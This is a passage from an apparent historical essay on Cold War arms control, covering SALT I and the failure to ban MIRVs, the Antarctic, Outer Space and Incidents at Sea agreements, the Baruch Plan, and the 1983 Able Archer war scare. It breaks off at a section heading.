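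A year later the Soviet Union was close enough to parity to negotiate, and on 1 July 1968 Johnson announced that the two governments would hold talks. Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia on 20 August, before the governments had announced a date, and the talks did not go ahead. Nixon won the November election and told Moscow that he would not be bound by anything Johnson agreed in his last weeks. The Soviet Foreign Ministry offered talks again on the day Nixon took office, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *SALT 1*. His administration took ten months to settle on a position. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969.

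No scare started these talks, which counts against premise 2. The Soviet Union agreed to talk once it had nearly caught up, as Ferguson's rival explanation would predict, and the one alarming event delayed the talks by more than a year. There is therefore no response time to measure, but the first agreements came five years and four months after Johnson's letter.

### What the two agreements limited

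Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed both agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The ABM Treaty, which had no end date, banned defences covering a whole country. It allowed each side two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site each. The treaty also banned ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers, so it covered some technologies that neither side had yet built.

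The Interim Agreement was to last five years while the two sides negotiated a fuller treaty. It froze the number of missile launchers, meaning silos on land and tubes on submarines. The United States could keep 1,054 launchers on land and the Soviet Union 1,618. At sea, the American limit was 656 and the Soviet limit 740, rising to 710 and 950 if a side dismantled older launchers. Neither side could dig new silos or make existing ones significantly larger, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*.

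The Interim Agreement did not limit how many warheads a missile carried or how accurate they were, and both sides could replace old missiles with better ones. It also did not limit bombers or the American aircraft and missiles based in Europe. Raymond Garthoff, who served on the American delegation, judges in *SALT Treaties* that the ABM Treaty was a significant achievement but that the Interim Agreement "was not significant as an arms control measure".

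### How several warheads change a first strike

The first multiple-warhead missiles scattered their warheads over one target. A missile with MIRVs carries a small extra stage, which engineers called a "bus". After the main rocket burns out, the bus points itself at the first target and releases a warhead, then adjusts its course and releases the next, so the warheads can land far apart.

Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in silos, and a warhead aimed at a silo has an 80 per cent chance of destroying it. If each missile carries one warhead, a country that strikes first can fire all 100 and expect to destroy 80. It then has no missiles left while its victim has 20, so striking first has left it worse off.

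If every missile instead carries three warheads, the attacker can aim two at each silo, which takes 200 warheads, or 67 missiles. Each silo has a 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent, chance of surviving both. The victim is left with about four missiles and 12 warheads, while the attacker still has 33 missiles and 99 warheads. The two forces are identical, so either side could gain this advantage by firing first. In a crisis, each government therefore has a reason to fire before the other does, even if neither wants a war.

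A missile with *m* warheads, each with a chance *p* of destroying its target, can destroy up to *m* × *p* enemy missiles on average. With one warhead, this average cannot exceed one, so an attacker uses up at least as many missiles as it destroys. With three warheads and *p* at 0.8, the average is 2.4. Accuracy matters as much as the number of warheads, because with three warheads and *p* at 0.3, the average is only 0.9.

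As Schelling recognised, freezing the number of silos made this worse in one respect. It limited the number of targets while the number of warheads that could hit them kept growing.

The example leaves out submarines and bombers. A country that lost all its silos could still retaliate from the sea. The Department of Defense's *SALT II*, an official history, records that in 1972 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff thought a successful strike on their silos "extremely difficult, if not impossible". MIRVs never made a first strike safe, but they removed one reason to wait in a crisis.

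### Testing while the diplomats prepared

The United States began its MIRV programme in January 1965, partly to get through the Soviet defences and partly because extra warheads were cheaper than extra missiles. The tests and deployments overlapped closely with the diplomacy:

| Date | Talks | MIRVs |
|---|---|---|
| January 1967 | Johnson proposes talks | American development under way |
| July 1968 | The two governments announce talks | |
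| August 1968 | The invasion of Czechoslovakia (20th) stops them | First flight test of Minuteman III (16th) |
| November 1969 | Talks open in Helsinki | American flight tests continue |
| April 1970 | Bargaining begins in Vienna | First Minuteman III placed in its silo (17th) |
| August 1970 | The Vienna round ends | First Minuteman III on alert (19th) |
| May 1971 | Nixon announces a framework for agreement | First American MIRVs at sea that year |
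| May 1972 | ABM Treaty and Interim Agreement | |
| 1973 | SALT II talks continue | Soviet flight tests begin |
| 1974 | Ford and Brezhnev agree on an outline for SALT II | First Soviet MIRVs on land-based missiles |
| June 1979 | SALT II | First Soviet MIRVs at sea that year |

Minuteman III was the American land-based missile designed to carry MIRVs. It first flew on 16 August 1968, four days before the invasion of Czechoslovakia, according to Air Force Materiel Command, and first went on alert on 19 August 1970, according to the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center. The Air Force therefore took two years and three days to go from first flight to a working weapon, less time than the diplomats took to get from Johnson's letter to their first meeting.

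The dates mattered because satellites and radar could observe a flight test in which one missile released several warheads, but once the missile was in its silo, nobody outside could tell whether it carried one warhead or several. In *Diplomatic and Strategic Impact of Multiple Warhead Missiles* (1969), a subcommittee of the House Committee on Foreign Affairs explained that when one side had tested enough to trust the weapon, the other would have to assume deployment was under way and respond. The subcommittee called this the "point of no return", and in October 1969 it found no firm evidence that either side had reached it. The Pentagon planned to finish testing in June 1970.

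### The proposals for a ban

In January 1967, State Department experts suggested a ban on testing any new kind of strategic weapon, which would have included MIRVs. McNamara also opposed the MIRV programme, because he expected the Soviet Union to copy it. By 1968 Johnson and his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, seemed willing to support a ban. They kept it out of the opening position because they expected the military to resist, but left themselves room to consider one if the Soviets proposed it. Garthoff believes that without the invasion they would have gone on to propose a complete ban on MIRVs and ABMs.

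Pressure for a MIRV ban grew in 1969. In April Senator Edward Brooke, a Republican, urged Nixon to propose that both countries stop testing at once, and 113 members of the House backed resolutions for a moratorium. In June Gerard Smith, who was to lead the American delegation, presented a plan called "Stop Where We Are", which would have frozen launchers and banned both MIRVs and ABMs. Smith warned that an agreement covering only some weapons would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". His agency predicted that 400 large Soviet missiles with eight warheads each could one day send 3,200 warheads against about a thousand American silos.

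The Pentagon had a reasonable case for continuing with MIRVs. Its research director, John Foster, told the House subcommittee that they would guarantee retaliation, because a single Soviet interceptor could not destroy warheads spread far apart. He therefore considered them stabilising. Critics answered that existing missiles could already overwhelm the Moscow system, and that if the Soviets expanded it, the United States would have time to respond less provocatively. A ban on ABMs would also have removed Foster's main argument. The ABM Treaty did remove it in 1972, but the United States continued to deploy MIRVs.

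Nixon forbade Smith to offer his plan. In Helsinki the American delegation was not even allowed to ask for Soviet views on MIRVs, and the Soviets did not raise the subject. In April 1970 the White House proposed a ban because Congress wanted one. The proposal prohibited testing and deployment but allowed production, which suited the United States because it had almost finished testing. It also required inspectors on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union, which had not started testing, rejected inspections and proposed a ban on production and deployment that would still allow tests.

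Kieninger concludes from the American archives that Nixon and Kissinger designed the offer to fail. In *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009), the arms control analyst Michael Krepon supports this with Kissinger's memoirs, in which Kissinger explained that the offer would give the administration a "positive public posture". The inspections may not have been necessary, since Kissinger's scientific advisers and an outside committee under John McCloy, a veteran presidential adviser, both thought that American intelligence could monitor a ban without them. In June 1970 McCloy warned Nixon that if a MIRV ban was left out now, it would probably be impossible to negotiate one later.

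It is harder to know whether the Soviet Union would have accepted a better offer. A ban on testing in 1969 would have left the Americans with some MIRV experience and the Soviets with none, and the Soviet counter-offer suggests that Moscow cared about that gap. But the Soviets also wanted to limit ABMs, and Smith thought, though nobody tested this, that ending MIRV testing was the one thing they might consider a fair exchange for stopping their missile build-up.

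### Too little time, or too little interest

Garthoff blames the failure largely on the lost year. He writes that between the autumns of 1968 and 1969 the United States successfully tested and developed deployable MIRVs, five years ahead of the Soviet Union, and that the negotiations therefore put no restrictions on them. On this account, premise 4 is right about the Cold War, and the failure resulted largely from an invasion that had nothing to do with missiles.

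The test schedule suggests there was still some time to agree a ban. By June 1969 the United States had flown seven tests of Minuteman III with MIRVs and planned 21 more over the following year. The talks opened seven months before that programme was due to end. The two governments could have paused testing while they negotiated, as they had with nuclear explosions in 1958. Kissinger advised against a pause because it would limit Nixon's options. The delay made a ban more difficult, but the officials in charge were also using the time to finish the weapon.

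So faster diplomacy would probably not have been enough. A government that expects to win a race has little reason to stop it early, and by the time its rival has caught up, both have the weapon. Premise 4 concerns how long agreement takes, but a short window can be missed just as easily because the leading side doesn't want an agreement.

Kissinger gave his own reasons in *A New Approach to Arms Control*, a 1983 essay in Time. He wrote that, in the mood of the Vietnam years, MIRVs were the only funded offensive programme that could counter the Soviet build-up. He and his colleagues also doubted that Soviet warheads would become accurate enough to threaten American silos in the foreseeable future, and he complained that the Soviets had ignored American hints about a ban. Krepon finds this complaint disingenuous and asks why anyone would only hint about something so important. According to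 the Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin, Kissinger joked with him that the Soviets were clever to suggest banning a weapon that only the Americans had.

### Regret, and the second treaty

In June 1972 Kissinger told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the United States would keep its lead in warheads even if the Soviets deployed MIRVs. But by March 1973 he was telling a colleague that without limits on Soviet MIRVs "we are going to have an unbelievable strategic problem". That May he proposed that the Soviet Union stop testing MIRVs on its land-based missiles, while the United States kept the ones it had. Brezhnev refused. Kissinger admitted in private that the American position was so cynical it embarrassed him.

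Kissinger came close to an apology in December 1974, when he told reporters he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully in 1969 and 1970. In 1979 he told the Senate that both countries would have been better off without MIRVs, and by 1983 he thought they had "doomed the SALT approach". William Hyland, who had worked for him, called leaving MIRVs unrestricted a "truly fateful decision". Yet Krepon points out that Kissinger had sent Nixon a memorandum in July 1970 describing how Soviet MIRVs would endanger American silos. He knew about the danger but gave it too little weight. In 2023 he argued that restraints on AI must come before states build it into their security systems, an order he had not followed with MIRVs.

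The launcher limits did little to hold back the number of warheads. Before 1970 each of the 1,054 American land-based missiles carried a single warhead. In June 1972 Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, wrote to Ronald Reagan that the 1,710 American missiles on land and at sea amounted to about 5,900 warheads, against 3,700 for the Soviet Union. Cameron gives a lower official forecast of around 3,200 American MIRVs by 1977. The two American figures evidently count different things, and Haig was trying to reassure a conservative who might oppose the agreement. On either count, the United States was adding thousands of warheads without adding a launcher. From 1974 the Soviet Union added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles.

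The second round of talks, SALT II, began in November 1972. Two years later Brezhnev and President Ford agreed in outline that each side could have 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, and that up to 1,320 launchers could hold missiles with MIRVs. Disputes over a Soviet bomber and American cruise missiles then held up the treaty. President Carter lost more time in 1977 by proposing deeper cuts, which the Soviets rejected. He and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979, almost 11 years after the first Minuteman III flight. The treaty allowed each side 1,200 missiles with MIRVs. In Time's *The Detente Dilemma*, Kissinger complained that this was 200 more than Brezhnev had offered in 1974, an offer Washington had thought intolerable at the time.

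The Senate never ratified SALT II, because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December. Both governments still kept to its main limits until 1986. By then the limits were too loose to remove the danger Smith had described in 1969, though they capped it.

### Did the two governments learn anything?

The ABM Treaty looks like complex learning in Nye's sense. Schelling and Morton Halperin had set out the theory behind it in 1961, arguing that each side should be able to survive an attack and retaliate, and that arms control should restrict whatever threatened that ability, including defences and accurate first-strike weapons. On the traditional reading, the two governments came to accept that they were both vulnerable and wrote this into the treaty.

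Recent historians have questioned that reading. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, uses the historian John Maurer's distinction between cooperative and competitive arms controllers. Cooperative arms controllers, such as Smith, wanted to limit both MIRVs and ABMs to protect mutual vulnerability. Competitive ones, including Nixon and his defence secretary, Melvin Laird, wanted to limit Soviet advantages in numbers and keep American advantages in technology. The Interim Agreement gave Nixon and Laird much of what they wanted.

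Their private papers support this view. In May 1969 Kissinger told Nixon that a ban on ABMs was "probably not in our interest", because it would make Soviet retaliation more effective. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) shows that the White House valued its own ABM system mainly as a bargaining chip, and that Congress was reluctant to pay for it. Funding survived in the Senate by a single vote in August 1969. A few weeks before the 1972 summit Nixon said of SALT, "I couldn't care less about it." In Knopf's terms, some individuals and one agency had learned, but the government's leaders had not.

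There is slightly better evidence of learning in Moscow. According to Burr, Soviet leaders had been strongly interested in missile defence since the 1940s, but by 1970 their chief negotiator worried that it was destabilising. However, they also had a practical reason to lose interest. CIA analysts concluded in August 1970 that the Soviets had scaled back the Moscow system, probably because they realised that a determined attack could defeat it. If that was the reason, the change was closer to simple learning.

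*Negotiating Primacy* also casts doubt on the American regrets, arguing that the race in MIRVs favoured the United States. By 1980 the Soviet Union kept an estimated 75 per cent of its strategic warheads on land-based missiles, which MIRVs could threaten, while the United States kept 24 per cent of its warheads on land-based missiles and half on submarines. Soviet engineers also struggled with accuracy, although the Americans did not know this. If this account is right, Kissinger's first guess about Soviet accuracy was better than his later alarm. Kieninger still calls the policy self-defeating, because it gave the Soviets a chance to overtake the United States and damaged détente. The two accounts judge the policy by different standards, and a country can gain on its rival while a crisis becomes more dangerous for both.

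Cameron offers a third interpretation, in which arms control helped the superpowers contain threats to their shared dominance and so reduce the risk of war. SALT responded to the public's weariness with the Cold War after Vietnam and limited Soviet launchers. New American weapons reassured allies such as West Germany, which might otherwise have wanted nuclear weapons of their own, and made the agreements more acceptable to conservatives and the Pentagon. Kennedy had made a similar concession in 1963 when he promised the Joint Chiefs underground testing. Cameron's interpretation explains why governments that wanted to avoid war left so much technology unrestricted, but it does not show that they had to leave MIRVs unrestricted.

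In a 1985 article, Schelling complained that negotiators had turned their attention from "the character of weapons to their numbers". Arms Control Wonk's *What Went Wrong with Arms Control?* (2013) quotes his verdict that the ABM Treaty was both the high point and the end point of successful arms control. The two governments argued over totals and neglected how accurate the weapons were, how quickly they could arrive and how many warheads could reach each target. Negotiators understandably concentrated on totals, because launchers were easy to count from a satellite and equal totals were easy to defend in public. But the value of a limit on numbers depends on what each unit is assumed to be able to do, and the Air Force had put the first three-warhead missile in its silo two years before Nixon and Brezhnev signed.

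## Agreements made without a great crisis: Antarctica, outer space and incidents at sea

The United States and the Soviet Union sometimes agreed on restraint without first coming close to war. They signed a treaty on Antarctica in 1959, a ban on nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967, and rules for encounters between their navies in 1972. These agreements are a hard test for premise 2, that scares drove the learning. They also bear on whether states can act before a crisis, as premise 5 requires. An earlier attempt, the American Baruch Plan of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, failed.

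### A continent without armies

Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in Washington on 1 December 1959. They agreed not to build military bases, conduct military operations or test weapons in Antarctica, and banned all nuclear explosions there. They may still use soldiers and military equipment for research, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. Any signatory may send observers anywhere on the continent at any time. In the test-ban talks, the Soviet Union was resisting inspectors on its own territory, but it could accept them in Antarctica, where it had little to hide.

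The superpowers gave up almost nothing in the Antarctic Treaty. Time's *Disarming the Penguins* pointed out that neither of them claimed any part of Antarctica. Seven other countries did, and the treaty froze their claims without settling them. No country had a military base to close, since the only settlements were about 50 scientific stations near the coast.

No crisis had occurred in Antarctica, but according to Beck, the leading powers feared during the 1950s that the Cold War was gradually spreading there. They also had a recent example of cooperation in the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, when scientists from both blocs worked on the continent. Miller describes scientific exploration as the Antarctic Treaty's main purpose.

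The final conference took less than seven weeks, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Antarctic Treaty* records no insurmountable disputes. Most of the work came earlier, in preparatory talks. Beck's *Preparatory meetings for the Antarctic Treaty, 1958–59* (1985) dates these from May 1958 to October 1959. The negotiators reached agreement by leaving out the hardest question, who owned the continent, just as negotiators left out underground tests in 1963. Some critics thought they had missed a chance to settle the ownership question.

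### Keeping bombs out of orbit

In the late 1950s military planners seriously considered putting nuclear weapons on satellites, which could pass over any country and release a warhead on command. *The Province of All Mankind* (Buono, 2025) describes the US Air Force's studies of such weapons. In 1961 the Soviet Union began work on a "fractional orbital" missile, which would travel part of the way round the Earth in a low orbit before coming down on its target. It could reach the United States from the south and so avoid the American warning radars, which faced north.

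In 1957, Western governments proposed reserving space for peaceful and scientific purposes. The Soviet Union refused because it was preparing to launch the first satellite and test its first intercontinental missile, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance*. In 1960, Eisenhower suggested a ban on nuclear weapons in space, but only with verification. The United States and the Soviet Union then made the idea part of their plans for general disarmament, where it stalled, as the hotline proposal did.

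In the spring of 1962 Canada surprised the Americans by proposing a ban that did not depend on wider disarmament. A secret committee advised Kennedy to oppose it because it included no inspections. Porteous (2025) explains in *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty* that the committee also saw difficulties with inspections. Existing instruments could not reliably detect a small warhead. Although the Americans suspected the Soviets of hiding things from inspectors, defence officials did not want foreigners near the rockets that launched American spy satellites.

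Kennedy asked that July whether the United States had to insist on inspection "on all subjects". The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that a ban without inspection would set a bad precedent and give the Soviets time to develop an orbital weapon in secret. On 2 October Kennedy nevertheless approved a ban in the form of a declaration, with each side using its own intelligence to check compliance. Two weeks later the Soviets replied that the United States would also have to give up its bases in Europe and Asia.

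They dropped this condition within a year. In September 1963 a Soviet diplomat told Raymond Garthoff, the committee's secretary and later a member of the SALT delegation, that Moscow had been "very wary" of inspections. Garthoff assured him that Washington would not insist on them, and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, soon publicly offered a ban. On 17 October the UN General Assembly adopted *Question of general and complete disarmament* (1963), better known as Resolution 1884, which welcomed the two governments' intention to keep such weapons out of space and called on all states to do the same.

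The resolution was not legally binding. The Outer Space Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed on 27 January 1967, turned it into law. The treaty bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, military bases and weapons tests on the moon, and claims to territory in space. The US Senate approved it by 88 votes to none.

Both governments gave up the option of putting bombs in orbit. The Americans also gave up inspections, and the Soviets dropped their demand about foreign bases. By the summer of 1963 the Soviets, who had begun to benefit from spy satellites of their own, had also stopped objecting to American ones. Buono considers this the biggest prize for Washington. The two governments were therefore protecting spy satellites, which both valued, and banning orbital bombs, which neither yet relied on.

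This case did involve some scares. In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb 400 kilometres above the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. The explosion damaged or destroyed eight of the 24 satellites then in orbit, and the radiation lasted for years. Buono argues that the worldwide outcry strengthened the case for protecting space, and that the Cuban missile crisis made all arms control more urgent. The crisis cannot explain the American decision, because Kennedy made it two weeks before he learned about the missiles in Cuba. It may have influenced the Soviet decision, though the assurance about inspections and the new Soviet satellites are also plausible reasons.

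### Whether the space powers had anything to surrender

Sceptics think the Outer Space Treaty succeeded because it banned something nobody wanted. The historian Walter McDougall called its protection of space "all show and no substance". In September 1962 the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, said publicly that putting nuclear weapons in orbit was "just not a rational military strategy". The CIA agreed that such weapons would have little military value in the near term, because ground-based missiles were more accurate and reacted faster.

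Soviet behaviour supports the sceptics. Moscow refused to discuss limits in 1957, when it was about to gain a lead, and agreed in 1963 to limits on a weapon it did not yet have. Buono reports that it tested its fractional orbital missile two days before signing the Outer Space Treaty. The missile was designed to come down before completing an orbit, so it arguably fell outside the ban. According to The Space Review, events in 1967 forced the Johnson administration to decide what counted as placing a weapon in orbit. The treaty also left both countries free to develop weapons for destroying satellites.

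Still, some people at the time thought that bombs in orbit could be useful. The Joint Chiefs expected that they might soon compete with missiles on land and in submarines. Schelling thought they might strengthen deterrence by making a surprise attack less likely to succeed, and complained that opponents had not considered them on their merits. Nobody could be sure who was right. A 1963 State Department paper recommended that the United States keep such weapons out of space as long as the Soviet Union did, but recognised that conditions might change. It is easier to give up a weapon when its value is uncertain and no military service has built its plans around it.

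The sceptics are probably right about why the two governments signed, but a promise that requires little sacrifice can become useful later. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites, which President Putin denied. That December 167 countries voted at the United Nations to reaffirm the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, with four against, the Arms Control Association reported. The treaty gives countries no right to inspect an object in orbit. In the 1960s the United States planned a spacecraft that could have approached other satellites, perhaps with a detector for nuclear material, but it cut the funding during the Vietnam War and never flew one. Dean Rusk had written in 1963 that "unforeseen events" might one day require more assurance. The governments made agreement easier by putting off the problem of verification, which remains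 unsolved.

Lawyers had argued since the 1950s about whether it was too early to make rules for space. Some thought the failure to control the atomic bomb in the 1940s showed what happens when law falls behind technology. Chester Ward, the US Navy's chief lawyer, disagreed. Seven months before the first satellite was launched, he compared writing space law to writing a highway code without knowing how cars perform. The treaty partly avoided his objection because it consisted mostly of broad principles and prohibitions. Detailed rules of conduct are harder to write without experience, but by the late 1960s the two navies had plenty of experience to draw on.

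### Collisions and mock attacks at sea

As the Soviet navy expanded in the 1960s, American and Soviet ships and aircraft followed each other closely around the world. Captains bumped each other's ships, pilots flew low over decks, and both sides practised attacks on each other. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) describes a collision in the Sea of Japan between Soviet warships and the USS *Walker*, an American destroyer trying to keep them away from an aircraft carrier. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber flew close to another American carrier several times, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing the bomber's crew.

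The United States had proposed talks that March, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970. In *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, Redden and Saunders (2012) give three reasons why it changed its position, and they think fear of escalation was probably the most important. A Soviet exercise in 1970 had involved more than 200 vessels, and in crowded waters a collision could draw in other ships before leaders had time to react. A Soviet interpreter privately told the Americans that the admirals also worried about how well their young captains handled their ships.

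Détente was a second reason. The third was that the two navies now had similar interests. Soviet intelligence ships had begun to operate off the American coasts, where they were as exposed to harassment as American ships were near the Soviet Union. Rules would let both sides keep spying with less risk to their crews.

William D. Smith's *Incidents-At-Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* recounts that naval staffs conducted the talks away from political attention, in two nine-day sessions. The first was in Moscow in October 1971 and the second in Washington the following May. The main dispute, according to Moss, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, was over distance. The Soviets wanted to specify how close ships and aircraft could come to each other, while the Americans preferred general standards of safe conduct. The Soviets gave way on the understanding that the two sides could return to the question.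 The American navy secretary, John Warner, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972, the day before Nixon and Brezhnev signed the SALT agreements.

### How the incidents agreement works

The agreement is a confidence-building measure that tells commanders what to do when they meet on the high seas:

- Ships must stay far enough apart to avoid a collision and must not disrupt the other side's formations. They must also keep clear of ships that are launching or landing aircraft.
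- Ships may watch the other navy but must not endanger or embarrass the ships they are watching.
- Crews must not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes, and must not shine searchlights at another ship's bridge.
- Ships in sight of each other must use agreed signals, including signals to show that they are exercising with a submerged submarine.
- Pilots must approach with caution. They may not perform aerobatics over ships or drop dangerous objects near them.
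- Each side must give advance notice of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft.

A protocol in 1973 extended the ban on simulated attacks to non-military ships. If a captain breaks the rules, the other navy can protest through a naval attaché, an officer posted to the embassy. Delegations from the two navies also meet each year to review incidents, so they can discuss repeated bad behaviour without it becoming a dispute between presidents. The rules and the yearly review make the agreement an attractive model for people who want to prevent clashes between autonomous military systems.

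### Evidence that the agreement worked

Incidents fell from about 100 a year to 40 within two years, according to Pedrozo, who cites another naval writer for the figures. In October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident between them.

It's hard to know how much of this was due to the agreement. Relations were improving anyway, and both governments wanted to avoid a clash, which would have made their navies more careful even without written rules. Incidents had dropped sharply in late 1968 and throughout 1969, before talks began, and then increased again in 1970. Redden and Saunders attribute the earlier drop partly to American complaints. A fall in the two years after 1972 could have been another temporary improvement.

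The years after détente are more informative. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Americans complained that Soviet ships and aircraft had broken the rules six times in about a week near the USS *Harlan County* in the Barents Sea. The rules had not ended harassment. In *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, Winkler (2022) recounts that American officials considered postponing the annual review, but a legal adviser persuaded them that it was the proper place to seek redress. The delegation went to Moscow in May but declined the more lavish social events. The Soviet officers were annoyed and kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

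In 1983 the navy secretary, John Lehman, said that when the Americans raised patterns of Soviet harassment at the reviews, "those practices stopped". After Soviet complaints, the Americans had also changed how they intercepted Soviet bombers. Lehman's praise is more convincing because he served in an administration that was very critical of the Soviet Union. His account shows that the reviews could correct particular habits, but we cannot tell from it how many collisions they prevented.

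The rules are less useful when a government creates danger on purpose. In 1988 Soviet ships bumped American ones that were asserting a right to pass through Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea. The United States and China made a vaguer agreement on maritime safety in 1998, but in 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane. Redden and Saunders conclude that the existing rules were sufficient to prevent such encounters at sea, but that China sometimes ignored them to make American surveillance near its coast riskier. The Soviet navy had accepted restraint at a time when it wanted to carry out similar surveillance itself.

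### Why an early start did not save the Baruch Plan

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States, presented a plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage everything that could contribute to a bomb, beginning with uranium mines. It would inspect all countries, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto its own punishment for a violation. Once the system was working, the United States would give up its bombs.

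Five days later the Soviet Union proposed reversing the order, so that all countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, all of which were American, and then work out controls. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not succeed without Soviet support.

The plan came early in the nuclear age, when the American arsenal was tiny and an arms race had hardly begun. But the two countries were in very unequal positions. The Soviets would have had to open their country to inspectors and stop their bomb programme while the United States still had its weapons. The Americans would still have known how to make more after destroying them. The Americans were unwilling to disarm first and rely on a closed state to keep its word. Both governments had understandable fears about the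 order of the steps, which better drafting could not have removed.

By 1946 it was already late for an agreement to control nuclear weapons, because the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union was determined to get it. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr had urged Churchill and Roosevelt to approach the Soviets before the bomb was ready, but they refused. An earlier offer might have caused less suspicion, but it would have required the United States to share control of a weapon it expected to need.

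### What lets states act early

| Proposal | What the superpowers would give up | How they could check | Time from first proposal or talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty | Bases that neither had | Observers anywhere, at any time | 19 months |
| Ban on bombs in orbit | Weapons that neither had deployed | Their own intelligence, which could not identify a warhead in orbit | About six years to the UN resolution, more than nine to the treaty |
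| Incidents at Sea Agreement | Harassment of each other's forces | Crews could see violations for themselves | Just over four years |
| Baruch Plan | American bombs and all national control of dangerous atomic work | International inspectors and managers | Never signed |

All the successful agreements required governments to give up little. It helped that compliance was easy to observe in Antarctica and at sea, but the two governments banned bombs from orbit without that advantage, probably because they had so little to gain by cheating. The Baruch Plan had by far the strongest inspections, which were one of the main reasons the Soviets rejected it.

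Agreement is also easier if nobody is using the technology yet, although two large navies agreed on rules for surveillance they were already conducting. Those rules allowed the surveillance to continue and banned only dangerous behaviour around it. Banning MIRVs would also have meant acting early, but the United States wanted to keep its lead. A government that hopes to act early therefore needs to consider who is ahead as well as whether anyone has deployed the technology.

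Premise 2 is too strong. States agreed on the Antarctic Treaty without a scare, and the navies learned from frequent small incidents, most of which did little damage. These incidents taught officers in detail what went wrong, which one great crisis might not have done. But these successes are weak evidence that states can make large sacrifices before a crisis, since they gave up little in any of these cases. Governments did not act quickly, either. Even the Antarctic Treaty, which required the least of them, took more than a year and a half.

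## Two scares of the 1980s: the Able Archer exercise and Chernobyl

In November 1983 parts of the Soviet air force went on an unusual alert during Able Archer, a NATO exercise. American analysts attributed the Soviet reaction to propaganda and ordinary military aims, and the US government did not review that judgement thoroughly until 1990. In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. Five months later, governments began signing two binding agreements on nuclear accidents.

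American and Soviet naval officers had learned from small incidents at sea because they saw them happen and met every year to discuss them. Very few people saw what happened during Able Archer, and nobody had the job of drawing lessons from it. Chernobyl spread radioactive dust across Europe, and an international agency already had staff who could help governments draft a treaty.

### A rehearsal for nuclear war

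Able Archer was an annual exercise in which NATO headquarters practised the procedures for ordering nuclear strikes. It consisted mostly of officers sending each other messages from command posts. In 1983 it came at the end of Autumn Forge, a longer series of manoeuvres. In the script, as Miles describes it in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the Soviet army invades Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway, then enters West Germany using chemical weapons. NATO replies with chemical weapons, then with nuclear strikes on East European cities, and finally with an all-out attack. Miles dates the exercise to 7–11 November. Others say it began on 2 or 3 November, but Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017), a letter to the journal *Survival*, disputes the earlier dates, citing a US Air Force report.

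Relations were already bad. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people aboard, and in October the United States had invaded Grenada. American missiles were about to arrive in West Germany, and one Soviet commander called them a "cocked pistol to Moscow's temple". The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, was too ill to appear in public.

The 1983 exercise also had new features. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) lists a radio-silent airlift of 19,000 American soldiers earlier in Autumn Forge, new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, and aircraft that taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. As a precaution, the White House kept President Reagan, Vice President Bush and the Joint Chiefs of Staff out of the exercise to make clear that it was only a rehearsal.

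### What Soviet forces did

On the evening of 2 November, Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany went on heightened alert. Regiments had orders to arm one squadron each and keep it ready to attack within 30 minutes. If the order applied to every regiment, at least 108 aircraft were on alert. These details come from a memorandum by Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, who in 1983 was the senior intelligence officer of the US Air Forces in Europe. The Office of the Historian published the memorandum in 2021. One Soviet squadron had asked to leave off a jamming device because of an unexpected weight problem, and Perroots's analysts inferred that its crews were loading weapons for war.

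Soviet air forces also stopped all flights except intelligence missions from 4 to 10 November. According to Jones and colleagues, helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would use them.

Perroots read the first report of the alert on 5 November. His commander asked whether to raise American forces' readiness, and Perroots advised him to wait. On 2 December, three weeks after the exercise, another report stated that the Soviet 4th Air Army had made "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Perroots later wrote that he did not know what he would have advised if he had seen that report at the time.

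The American warning system missed most of the Soviet alert. Analysts took about a week to notice that Soviet aircraft had stopped flying, because the pause ran into a weekend and then the Soviet national holiday on 7 November. While the exercise was under way, nobody mentioned the Soviet reaction in the president's daily intelligence briefing.

### Two American verdicts

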